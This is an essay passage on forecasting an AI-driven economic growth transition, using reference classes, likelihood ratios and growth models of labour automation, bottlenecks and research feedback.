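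Hanson argued in his defence that some concepts have earned more trust than others. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) quotes him as saying that new theories are too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar matters before applying them to remote ones: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Hanson said he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He wanted forecasters to prefer categories that a substantial intellectual community had already found useful for related problems.

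Hanson's standard is reasonable, and "self-improving intelligence" did not meet it in 2008. But the list of 24 technologies meets it at least as well as his own list of transitions does, because economists regularly use the concept of a general-purpose technology and still dispute whether history divides into growth modes at all.

Muehlhauser argued that an outside view works best when the past cases have a similar causal structure to the new one, and that an inside view works best when we understand the causes well and few past cases share them. One of his examples is the speed at which a processor carries out steps in sequence. It had risen for decades through several kinds of hardware, so an outside view would have predicted further growth. But the physics of heat suggested a limit around 2005, and the trend broke down in 2004.

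One reader suspected hindsight, so a researcher later checked the forecasts made at the time. The industry's published roadmaps had identified the main physical obstacles well in advance and accurately predicted when they would arise. But the researcher found no one who had predicted that these obstacles would stop progress, and for several years the roadmaps continued to include speed targets that proved far too high. The case still supports departing from a record when we can identify what sustained it and have good evidence that those conditions are about to change. It also shows how hard it is to be confident of such a change beforehand.

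### Naming and combining methods

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that forecasters name their method instead of using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". He had heard people apply "outside view" to trend extrapolation, expert surveys, gut feelings about what sounds strange, and much else. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people trusted the other methods because they shared a label with reference-class forecasting, which experiments had shown to work.

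Kokotajlo reserves the term "reference-class forecasting" for comparisons with a fairly large number of closely similar cases, and calls a comparison with a few loosely similar ones an analogy. By this standard, Hanson's forecast of inequality is an analogy to about four past transitions, combined with an extrapolation of their trend. The 8% rate is closer to reference-class forecasting, though the wheel and the aeroplane are not closely similar to AI.

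A critical reviewer thought Kokotajlo had gone too far, because people misuse many useful terms and it would be enough to ask what someone means. Another reader offered a compromise that seems sensible. They still found it helpful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, but agreed that calling Hanson's model an outside view overstated its strength.

Muehlhauser proposed using several reference classes and weighting each by its relevance. To choose a restaurant, you might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and your usual taste in food. You can then adjust the result for anything you know about the specific case. If you have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, the reviews become a poor guide to tonight's dinner. He also suggested saying "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

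Combining classes doesn't remove the need for judgement, because the result can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% of the weight to the general-purpose technologies, 20% to the 100 major events and 10% to taw's class. The rates for these classes are 8.3%, 2% and 0%, so the combined probability is 6%. If the forecaster moves 10 points of weight from the technologies to Yudkowsky's class, whose two cases were both followed by enormous change, the combined probability rises to 15%.

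### Updating by likelihood ratio

Once a forecaster has a starting rate, the special features of AI can raise or lower it. A likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the share of cases with the outcome that have the feature, divided by the share of cases without the outcome that have it. To apply the ratio, we write the starting rate as odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

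In the argument about aliens, for example, Hanson said that the intact stars we see are weak evidence that aliens don't eat stars. A reader asked for his likelihood ratio, and a reply suggested that it was very large. Suppose we would have a 99% chance of seeing damaged stars if star-eating aliens lived within radio range, and a 1% chance otherwise. Seeing none is then 99 times as likely if there are no such aliens within range. Someone who began 90% sure that there were (odds of 9 to 1) should move to odds of 9 to 99, or about 8%.

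Two of the 24 technologies started a faster growth mode, so the starting odds are 2 to 22, or 1 to 11. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 11, a probability of 10/21, or 48%. Counting gives about the same answer. If both had the feature, a ratio of 10 means that only about two of the other 22 had it, so about half of the roughly four technologies with the feature started a faster mode.

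| Starting rate | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 50 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 24 | 21% | 48% | 82% | 11 |
| 2 in 100 | 6% | 17% | 51% | 49 |
| 2 in 2,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 999 |

A forecaster can therefore accept a low base rate and still expect a transition, but the lower the rate, the stronger the evidence about AI has to be. Two forecasters who agree that the ratio is 10 will still get different results, 48% and 17%, if they start from different lists.

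### Testing Steven's argument

Steven argued that if Hanson could call AI special among historical events, others could call an AI-driven transition special among transitions. We can test this by writing G for a growth-mode transition, F for the special features of AI, and S for a sharply unequal outcome, such as one basement AI taking over the world. The probability of an unequal transition is:

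P(G and S given F) = P(G given F) × P(S given G and F)

A forecaster has to use AI's features to get a high value for the first factor, since most major events caused no transition. For the second factor, Hanson relied on past transitions, in which early adopters gained less each time. But none of those transitions had AI's features, so they are evidence about P(S given G). This equals P(S given G and F) only if the features don't affect inequality once a transition has begun.

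Hanson gave no figure for the chance of a sharply unequal transition, so suppose the past cases support 5%. Suppose also that the features have a likelihood ratio of 10 for a transition, which raises its chance from 8.3% to 48%. A separate ratio for inequality measures how much more common the features are in sharply unequal transitions than in others.

| Ratio for inequality | P(S given G and F) | P(G and S given F) |
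|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 14% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 34% | 16% |

All four rows use the same ratio for a transition. However, if AI could replace workers cheaply and many competing companies sold it, growth might rise a great deal while the gains were widely shared, and the ratio for inequality could be below 1. If AI instead let its owner do without workers, suppliers and trading partners, the same ability to replace labour would remove the interdependence that Hanson expected to limit inequality. Keeping the code secret may also give an owner a bigger lead without making the world economy grow faster.

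Steven was therefore right that Hanson could not use the features of AI to predict a transition and then exclude them when predicting how unequal it would be. But those features need not change both probabilities by the same amount, so Steven was wrong if he meant that every argument for a transition comes with an equally strong argument for inequality. His argument removes one reason for thinking a takeover unlikely, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

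Hanson's forecast of moderate inequality could still be correct, but the record of past transitions isn't enough to establish it. He would have to argue from the details of AI that it preserves or strengthens information sharing and interdependence. The same applies to his forecast that the economy would double every week to month, which he also based on transitions without AI.

The formula covers only sharply unequal outcomes that accompany a transition, so someone worried about the basement AI would have to add the probability of a takeover that happens without a transition.

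### Why the ratio has to come from theory

Ideally, we would estimate the ratio for a transition from history, by counting how often each feature appeared in technologies that changed the growth mode and in those that did not. With only two transitions, we can learn very little from the count. Even if farming and the factory system both had some feature, the true share of transitions with that feature could be quite low. If the share were only 22%, there would still be a 5% chance of finding the feature in both.

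Shared features are also easy to find after the fact. Suppose someone examines 100 unrelated features that each belong to half of all technologies. About 25 of them will belong to both farming and the factory system by chance. The searcher can then pick the ones that few other technologies on the list had and conclude that these features cause transitions.

The two features that matter most for AI are its capacity to replace human labour across nearly all work and its capacity to do research. None of the 24 technologies had either in full. The share with each feature is therefore 0 of 2 among transitions and 0 of 22 among misses, and the ratio of these shares is undefined. Laplace's rule makes matters worse by turning 0 of 2 into 1/4 and 0 of 22 into 1/24, which gives a ratio of 6 in favour of a transition. Any feature that no past technology had, however trivial, would get the same ratio,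 because there are fewer transitions than misses.

The ratio therefore has to come from a theory of what makes economies grow. A theory might imply, for instance, that growth speeds up when machines can do the work that people now do, because it is much quicker to build machines than to raise and train workers. The theory could be wrong, so a forecaster also has to decide how far to trust it. If t is the probability that the theory is correct, and p is the chance of a transition if it is, then:

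P(G given F) = t × p + (1 − t) × base rate

Suppose the theory gives a 90% chance of a transition and the forecaster thinks it 40% likely to be correct. With a base rate of 8.3%, the probability of a transition is 41%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 8. If the theory predicted a transition with certainty, the ratio would rise only to 9. A ratio of 50, which gives a probability of 82%, would require the forecaster to be 80% sure of a theory that predicts a transition with certainty. Few theories about the long-run growth of the world economy deserve that much trust. For simplicity, the formula uses the base rate if the theory is wrong, although some other theory might give a higher or lower figure.

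A reader of Bostrom's book suggested checking how often people in the past had reasons as good as those for AI to expect an explosive change that then did not happen. Any such argument since the Industrial Revolution has so far been a false alarm, because there has been no further transition. Nobody seems to have counted them. If one in ten technologies that left the growth mode unchanged had attracted arguments this good, the existence of good arguments for AI could not support a likelihood ratio above 10. That limit would hold even if every real transition had attracted them too.

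### Counting each feature once

When a case has several special features, it is tempting to multiply their ratios. Two thermometers that both show a fever are better evidence than one, but if the second simply copies the reading of the first, it adds nothing. The correct formula for two features is:

combined ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

Suppose the capacity to replace human labour has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the capacity to do research would have a ratio of 5 on its own. Multiplying them gives 50, which raises the 8.3% base rate to 82%. But research is a kind of human labour, so AI that can do nearly all human work can probably do research too, whether or not it changes the growth mode. In that case the second feature adds almost no evidence, the combined ratio stays near 10, and the probability is 48%. If research adds a little, with a ratio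 of 1.5 given the first feature, the probability is 58%.

A forecaster can also count a feature twice without noticing, first when choosing the reference class and again when adjusting the base rate. Someone might choose the 24 general-purpose technologies over the 100 major events because AI could affect almost every industry. That choice raises the starting rate from 2% to 8.3%, the same change as a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. If this forecaster then assigns AI's features a ratio of 10, and this includes its breadth, the result is 48%. Dividing the 10 by 4.5 or going back to the list of 100 corrects the mistake, and either way the probability is 17%.

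## Machines that can replace human labour

Steam engines and computers made workers more productive, but people still had to run them. AI that surpassed humans could do the work itself, and its owners could add more AI workers by building hardware and copying software. Firms today can reinvest their profits in more factories, but they can't expand the human workforce that way. Labour is also the largest input to rich economies, where wages make up about two thirds of income.

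Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. In his report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson argued that labour was accumulable until about 1880, because extra output allowed the population to grow. Families in developed countries then began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and growth soon stopped accelerating. Machine workers would make labour accumulable again. Davidson expected history to repeat itself, because growth had accelerated when labour was accumulable in the past. He accepted that he was also claiming "this time is different" in one sense, since he expected far higher returns from AI than from other research.

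That precedent supports faster growth, but not any particular speed, which depends on how quickly and cheaply people can build the machines.

### Why capital alone runs into diminishing returns

Davidson gives the example of distributing more and more laptops around the world. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one. A standard formula for the whole economy shows the same effect:

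output = technology × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

If capital increases eightfold while technology and the number of workers stay the same, output only doubles. Each machine then produces a quarter as much as before.

This matters for growth because people have to pay for new machines out of output. If they save a fixed share s of it, the stock of machines grows at this rate:

g = s × (output per unit of machine capital) − depreciation

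Suppose the world produces about one dollar of output a year for every three dollars of capital, a ratio of 1/3. If people save a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3% a year. With eight times as much capital and the same workers, output would only double, so the ratio would fall to 1/12. Saving would then pay for new machines equal to about 2% of the stock each year while 5% wore out, so the stock would shrink.

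That limit disappears if machines do all the work, because twice as many machines then produce twice as much and the ratio stays the same. But if the ratio stays at 1/3, the economy continues to grow at 3%. Replacing human labour removes a reason for growth to slow down, but it speeds growth up only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce.

With a ratio of 2, a machine produces output worth its own cost in six months. Computer hardware may become obsolete quickly, so suppose depreciation is 30% a year. If the economy saves 25% of its output, growth is 0.25 × 2 − 0.30, or 20% a year. At the same saving and depreciation rates, the economy needs a ratio of about 1.7 to grow at 12%, the smallest speed-up that counts as a transition, and 2.4 for explosive growth. Both ratios are several times today's.

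### What the machine workers would cost

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), Hanson doubted that any single technology could soon cause very fast growth. He argued that investors race to start each project as soon as it looks marginally profitable, so the growth rate depends on the worst project that anyone still funds. A technology can therefore raise the growth rate only by improving almost every form of capital. Even if generating electricity became free, he wrote, the effect would be minor at first, because most of the price of electricity covers delivery.

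Three months later, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he announced a model of a technology that might be broad enough. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, defines the supply of labour as the number of people plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. While computers are expensive, nobody builds such machines, and wages rise with output. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build the machines in huge numbers, and wages fall as fast as computer prices do. People could still grow richer if they owned a steady share of the capital.

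Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years and that general technology improves by 1% a year. Under these assumptions, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If people keep some jobs, so that human labour's share falls from 25% to 5% rather than to zero, the doubling time is 27 months.

Nearly all of the speed-up comes from falling computer prices. The table uses Hanson's equation and settings, changing only how fast prices fall.

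| Computer prices halve every | Growth once machines replace workers |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 45% |
| 4 years | 25% |
| 8 years | 15% |
| Never | 4.3% |

In the last row, growth is no faster than it was before machines replaced anyone.

Hanson meant these estimates to be conservative, since technology in this version improves at a fixed pace whatever the economy does. When he let costs fall with production experience instead, a drop in human labour's share from 25% to 24.1% cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. A model this sensitive is a poor guide to how fast growth would be. He also defended his results by citing his historical projections, which gave a median date of about 2025 for a transition to a doubling time of one to two years, but no such transition has happened.

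Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked how much a machine worker could cost if the economy was to grow by more than 30% a year without any technological progress. Their answer depends on the share of output that people save:

cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

If people save a quarter of output, the limit is about $20,700. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the actual cost at $15,000, below the limit, assuming that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that AI software could match its efficiency. With a higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. If that trend continued, the higher cost would fall to the $20,700 limit in about seven years.

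These costs leave out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each, roughly five times the limit, though office work needs no robot and mass production could make robots much cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed that depreciation is small. If it is about 30% a year, people would have to save roughly 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done, instead of 20%.

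These results allow a first estimate of the likelihood ratio for AI's capacity to replace labour. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the theory of accumulable labour is correct, and otherwise uses the base rate of 8.3%. If the theory guaranteed a transition, the probability of a transition would be 54%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 13. But the theory predicts a transition only if machine workers are cheap. If the forecaster gives that condition a 70% chance, the probability falls to 39% and the ratio to about 7. The 50% and 70% are judgements, but some discount for cost is hard to avoid because plausible estimates of the brain's computing power differ tenfold.

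### The bottleneck objection

Machines have been taking over human tasks for more than 200 years, and growth has not exploded. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, discuss a simple model in which automation should have raised growth steadily. Output per worker grows in the long run at this rate:

growth = rate of technological progress / (1 − capital's share of income)

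With technological progress of 1.3% a year, growth is about 2% if capital earns a third of income and 4% if it earns two thirds. Capital's share and the growth rate have both been relatively stable, though both should have risen as machines took over more tasks.

Aghion and his co-authors considered an economy in which tasks complement each other. In Davidson's example of a cheese sandwich, machines make the bread and cheese very quickly but a person has to put them together, so the number of sandwiches depends on how fast that person works. Growth in this kind of economy depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve." Farming was once a very large part of the economy, but it became a small part after machines made food cheap, so further progress in farming now adds little to total growth.

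The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, a shortage in one task limits total output, however much people have of everything else. Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and that machines can do 90% of tasks. Then:

output = 1 / (0.1/h + 0.9/m)

Here h is the amount of work done on the tasks that still need people, m is the amount done on the tasks machines do, and both equal 1 today. If machines do ten times as much work on their tasks, output rises 5.3-fold. If they do 100 times as much, it rises 9.2-fold. Even if the machines' 90% of the work becomes free and unlimited, output rises only tenfold, which is a level effect like the potato's but far larger. After that, output grows only as fast as the work done on the remaining 10%. If people get better at those tasks by 1% a year, the whole economy grows by 1% a year, more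 slowly than it does now.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used data on American industries to estimate how much such "weak links" matter. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gap was 5 points in the February abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2026), and the numbers may change again, according to the March version. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to a summary of their talk in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026).

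Jones and Tonetti's forecasts for AI vary widely with the scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). If world output grew that fast for three doublings, it would pass the test for a transition. Whether weak links prevent a transition therefore depends on how soon machines take over the tasks that hold output back. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

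Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will be delayed until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, but he does not rule out fast growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites Jones's essay as a reason to expect only a modest effect in the medium term, although Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. A delay of a decade or two has little bearing on the conditional question, which has no deadline and assumes AI more capable than any person.

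### How large could a one-time gain be?

A tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings of output. If it arrived evenly over 20 years, it would add about 12% a year and could pass the test for a transition, even though growth would fall back afterwards. Over 40 years, it would add only 6% a year. Automation could therefore cause several decades of unprecedented growth without permanently raising the growth rate.

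The gain is also larger if people move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. In the example, ten times as many people would then work on the last 10% of tasks, and output would rise 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu's formulas give the following gains when machine work is free and unlimited.

| Tasks that still need people | Elasticity | Gain if workers stay put | Gain if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
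| 10% | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 10% | 1/3 | 3-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 25% | 1/3 | 2-fold | 8-fold |

Three doublings require an eightfold gain. Every row reaches that if workers move to other jobs, but only the first row does if they stay in their current ones. The real result would fall between these cases, since retraining takes time and not everyone can do every job.

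Erdil and Besiroglu consider an elasticity of 1/3 too pessimistic, because studies of the American economy put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. But these studies measure how easily firms replace workers with equipment today, which may differ from how easily one task can substitute for another once machines do most of them. Unlimited machine work is also a generous assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware that existed in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

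Automating a task raises output more when fewer tasks are left to automate. With an elasticity of 0.5, free automation of half of all tasks doubles output, and automation of 90% multiplies it by ten. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten again. If machines took over one percentage point of tasks each year, output would grow by an average of 1.4% a year over the first 50 years, even if no worker changed tasks. Between 90% and 99%, it would grow by 29% a year. This could explain why two centuries of automation did not cause explosive growth and why automating the last tasks still might. A forecast of fast growth therefore depends heavily on machines being able to do nearly every task.

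Epoch AI, a research group, combined several of these ideas in *GATE* (2025), a model in which spending on computing power affects the share of tasks that AI can do, which in turn affects investment and growth. Users can change the assumptions in an online version. This can help show which assumptions affect the results, but not whether they are correct.

In an interview for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell questioned whether work divides into separate tasks at all. He described someone who had to email him and then discuss the email with him on a call. An AI could write the email faster, but she would then have to study its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker overall. If many jobs are like this, automating half the tasks may do nothing, and the gains may arrive late but suddenly, when AI can do the whole job.

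### Can people work around a bottleneck?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached a very different conclusion from Jones and Tonetti by separating bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In his model, AI can do all the bottleneck work, and the economy automates all of it as computing power expands. Output then rises in proportion to computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People may keep doing some supplementary work indefinitely. Fortune (2026) explains that much of today's work may remain unautomated because it isn't important enough to justify the computing power.

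Once the bottleneck work is automated, growth in Restrepo's model depends on how fast computing power expands, so the cost of machines matters again. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praised his economic definition of human-level AI for making a rigorous discussion possible. But the definition also removes the bottleneck objection by assuming that AI can do the essential tasks, which Jones expects to remain difficult.

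Restrepo's assumption is more reasonable for AI that surpasses humans in general ability than for today's systems. If such AI can learn any task as quickly as a person can, any bottleneck must come from something other than a lack of ability. Davidson adds that firms could reorganise their work to avoid a task that machines can't do.

People may still want other people to do certain work, such as care, sport or religious services. Davidson thought this might slow growth eventually, but not immediately. While such work accounts for only a small part of spending, other goods and services could still grow explosively. It would dominate the economy only if nearly all spending went to it and governments spent almost nothing on military technology that machines could produce. Davidson thought this unlikely, and it seems so unless states agree to limit their arms.

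### Energy, land, regulation and demand

Some inputs can't grow with output even if machines do all the work. Erdil and Besiroglu used the historical record to estimate how likely such a bottleneck is. Population growth became a bottleneck after economic growth had sped up about 30-fold since the early farming era. From this single case, they used a version of Laplace's rule to estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold. They lowered that estimate after examining the most likely bottlenecks. Because one case is very little evidence, their analysis of specific bottlenecks deserves more weight than the 40% estimate.

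The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly 1,000 times as much energy as people use, by their figures. Land is scarcer. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand about 67-fold. If land use grew in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would use all the habitable land in about 16 years. These limits rule out a century of explosive growth, but they leave room for about six doublings, twice as many as the test requires. The practical limit may be how fast people can build power stations and mines. China's economy has sustained about 10% annual growth, mostly while catching up with richer countries, so 12% is close to what large economies have managed before and 30% is far beyond it.

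Governments could also slow the use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to Britain's attempts to keep its industrial technology at home by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and firms to export machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But Britain was trying to stop other countries from industrialising. A government that required a human doctor or judge would be regulating work within its own borders, which is easier to enforce. Such rules would act like the bottleneck in the table, because some tasks would still legally require people. They would hold back world growth for long only if most large economies adopted them.

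Demand could also limit growth, because machine workers add to production without adding human consumers. World product could rise 100-fold only if the average person consumed, or invested, about 100 times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its wealthiest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. Such growth would also be hard to measure. Trammell pointed out that in an economy that produced only horses, measured output would grow without limit as the horses multiplied, yet their owner might prefer what a middle-class American consumes today to any number of horses. Sustained growth probably needs new products as well as more copies of old ones, so it depends partly on research.

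Some people worry instead that displaced workers would have too little money to buy what the machines produced. Imas worked through several models of this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and concluded that the conditions needed for the economy to shrink were probably too unrealistic to hold. His conclusion doesn't rule out disappointing growth.

### From growth models to a likelihood ratio

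Erdil and Besiroglu accepted the base-rate argument for most new technologies, including fusion power, which could be valuable without causing explosive growth. But they thought AI able to do most or all human work was an exception, because under almost every standard growth model, it has a substantial chance of causing such growth. The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they share many assumptions and economists have tested them only in economies where people did most of the work.

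Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI that could replace human workers arrived, and that any probability below 20% was unreasonably low. Davidson gave it a probability of more than one third if such AI arrived. He multiplied this by a chance of more than 30% that the AI would arrive in time, which made the overall probability of explosive growth by 2100 more than 10%. In the outline of his appendices, he gave a less cautious overall figure of about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson attaches no such condition in his outline. If 30% is the overall probability, the conditional one must be higher, since the AI may not arrive.

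With a base rate of 8.3%, it takes a likelihood ratio of 5.5 to reach Davidson's probability of one third, and a ratio of 11 to reach Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds. Both estimates include the effects of AI on research, so the ratio for replacing labour alone should be lower. They are also estimates for explosive growth, which is not the same outcome as a transition.

The discount for expensive machines lowered the ratio to about 7. The next table adds a discount for bottlenecks, keeping the 50% trust in the theory and the 70% chance of cheap machine workers. Its first column shows the chance that all bottlenecks, including energy and regulation, would still allow three doublings at 12% a year or more.

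| Chance that bottlenecks leave enough room | Probability of a transition | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 6 |
| 60% | 25% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.9 |

The first row fits Restrepo's view, and the last fits the view that a few essential tasks will long remain hard to automate. The middle row seems the most reasonable for AI that surpasses humans, because it could do most of the tasks that now limit growth, but law, construction and human preferences could still make the gains arrive gradually over many decades. A ratio of about 4 raises the probability of a transition from 8% to about 27%. With the 2% base rate from the list of 100 major events, the same ratio gives only 8%.

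## AI that does research

Research differs from other work that AI could take over because it produces new technology, which can include better AI. If AI built a successor that was better at research, and that successor did the same, progress might keep speeding up without any extra human effort. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't follow, because the difficulty of making discoveries may grow faster than AI's ability to make them.

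Earlier inventions also helped people do research. Writing let them record what they knew, printing made those records cheap to copy, and scientific societies and journals helped researchers build on each other's results. But people still had to come up with the ideas and run the experiments, so the pace of discovery still depended on how many people did research. Neither writing nor printing led quickly to a faster growth mode.

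Technologies have also helped to improve themselves, as when engineers use computers to design faster chips. Some writers call any such contribution "recursive self-improvement", a definition that covers almost every technology in history. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and the computing power used for training, stopped growing.

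### The research feedback equation

A standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s for whole economies, gives a condition for this:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research effort. For AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard falls. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a system to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

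The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries help researchers find more, and negative if they have used up the easy ones and left harder ones. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.

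Suppose first that people do all the research. If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. To keep growth steady, research effort has to keep rising, and in the long run:

growth rate of A = λ / (1 − φ) × growth rate of R

Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress in those industries has required ever more research.

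An aid such as printing acts like a one-time rise in R. For example, if φ and λ are both 0.5 and a new tool doubles every researcher's productivity, technology at first improves about 41% faster. The growth rate then drifts back to its old value, and technology ends up at twice the level it would otherwise have reached (a level effect). Organised science did more than raise the level once, because it also drew growing numbers of people into research, but the supply of people is limited.

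If AI does the research, R rises with A. In the simplest case, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(φ + λ). Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up only if φ + λ exceeds 1. When the sum is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and when it is 0.7, each takes 23% longer. The table shows how long later doublings take if the first takes ten months.

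| φ + λ | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8.7 months | 7.6 months | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 1.0 | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 12.3 months | 15.2 months | 23 months | 65 months |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about six and a half years. Something would stop the process before then, most likely by lowering φ or λ. In the last row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, a possibility that Good overlooked.

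AI that can do research differs in kind from printing because it adds researchers instead of making existing ones more productive. But research effort has risen with technology before, when higher output still led to larger populations. AI would restart that feedback, so it differs from population growth only in degree. The difference is very large, though, because each round would take as long as training a new system and building chips to run it, instead of a human generation. AI that only assists human researchers is closer to printing, since the parts of research that people have to do would still limit progress.

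### How large are the returns to research?

If φ is below 1, then φ + λ exceeds 1 exactly when λ / (1 − φ) exceeds 1. Economists call this ratio the return to research. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so economists can estimate it without measuring φ and λ separately.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort triples too, because staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The return to research effort is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down.

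Other estimates of algorithmic progress fall on either side of that boundary. The table applies the same formula to several of the cited estimates, assuming research effort triples each year. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
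| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining in general | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, a higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than assumed and progress is not, the return is lower than in the table.

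A return above 1 is enough to sustain the feedback only if research effort doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency does. To find out how strongly effort responds, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They calculated that the feedback would sustain itself if each point on the index raised research effort by 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual figure using Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research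 effort by just under half. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

This conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in the last row of the table, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% exceeds it. But the 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only one of the inputs to research. In a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, two of the economists said their calibration was a first draft and very loose. They did not find the evidence for any particular obstacle overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

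### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers, like human ones, need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for the final training of its products, and most of the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing those computers might spend most of their time waiting. It is unclear whether they could make up for this by designing better experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

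Progress can also stall when AI improves only some of the steps in a process. Suppose training requires two procedures that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that procedure needed no computing power, the total would still be 50, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then slows until AI can improve the other procedure too.

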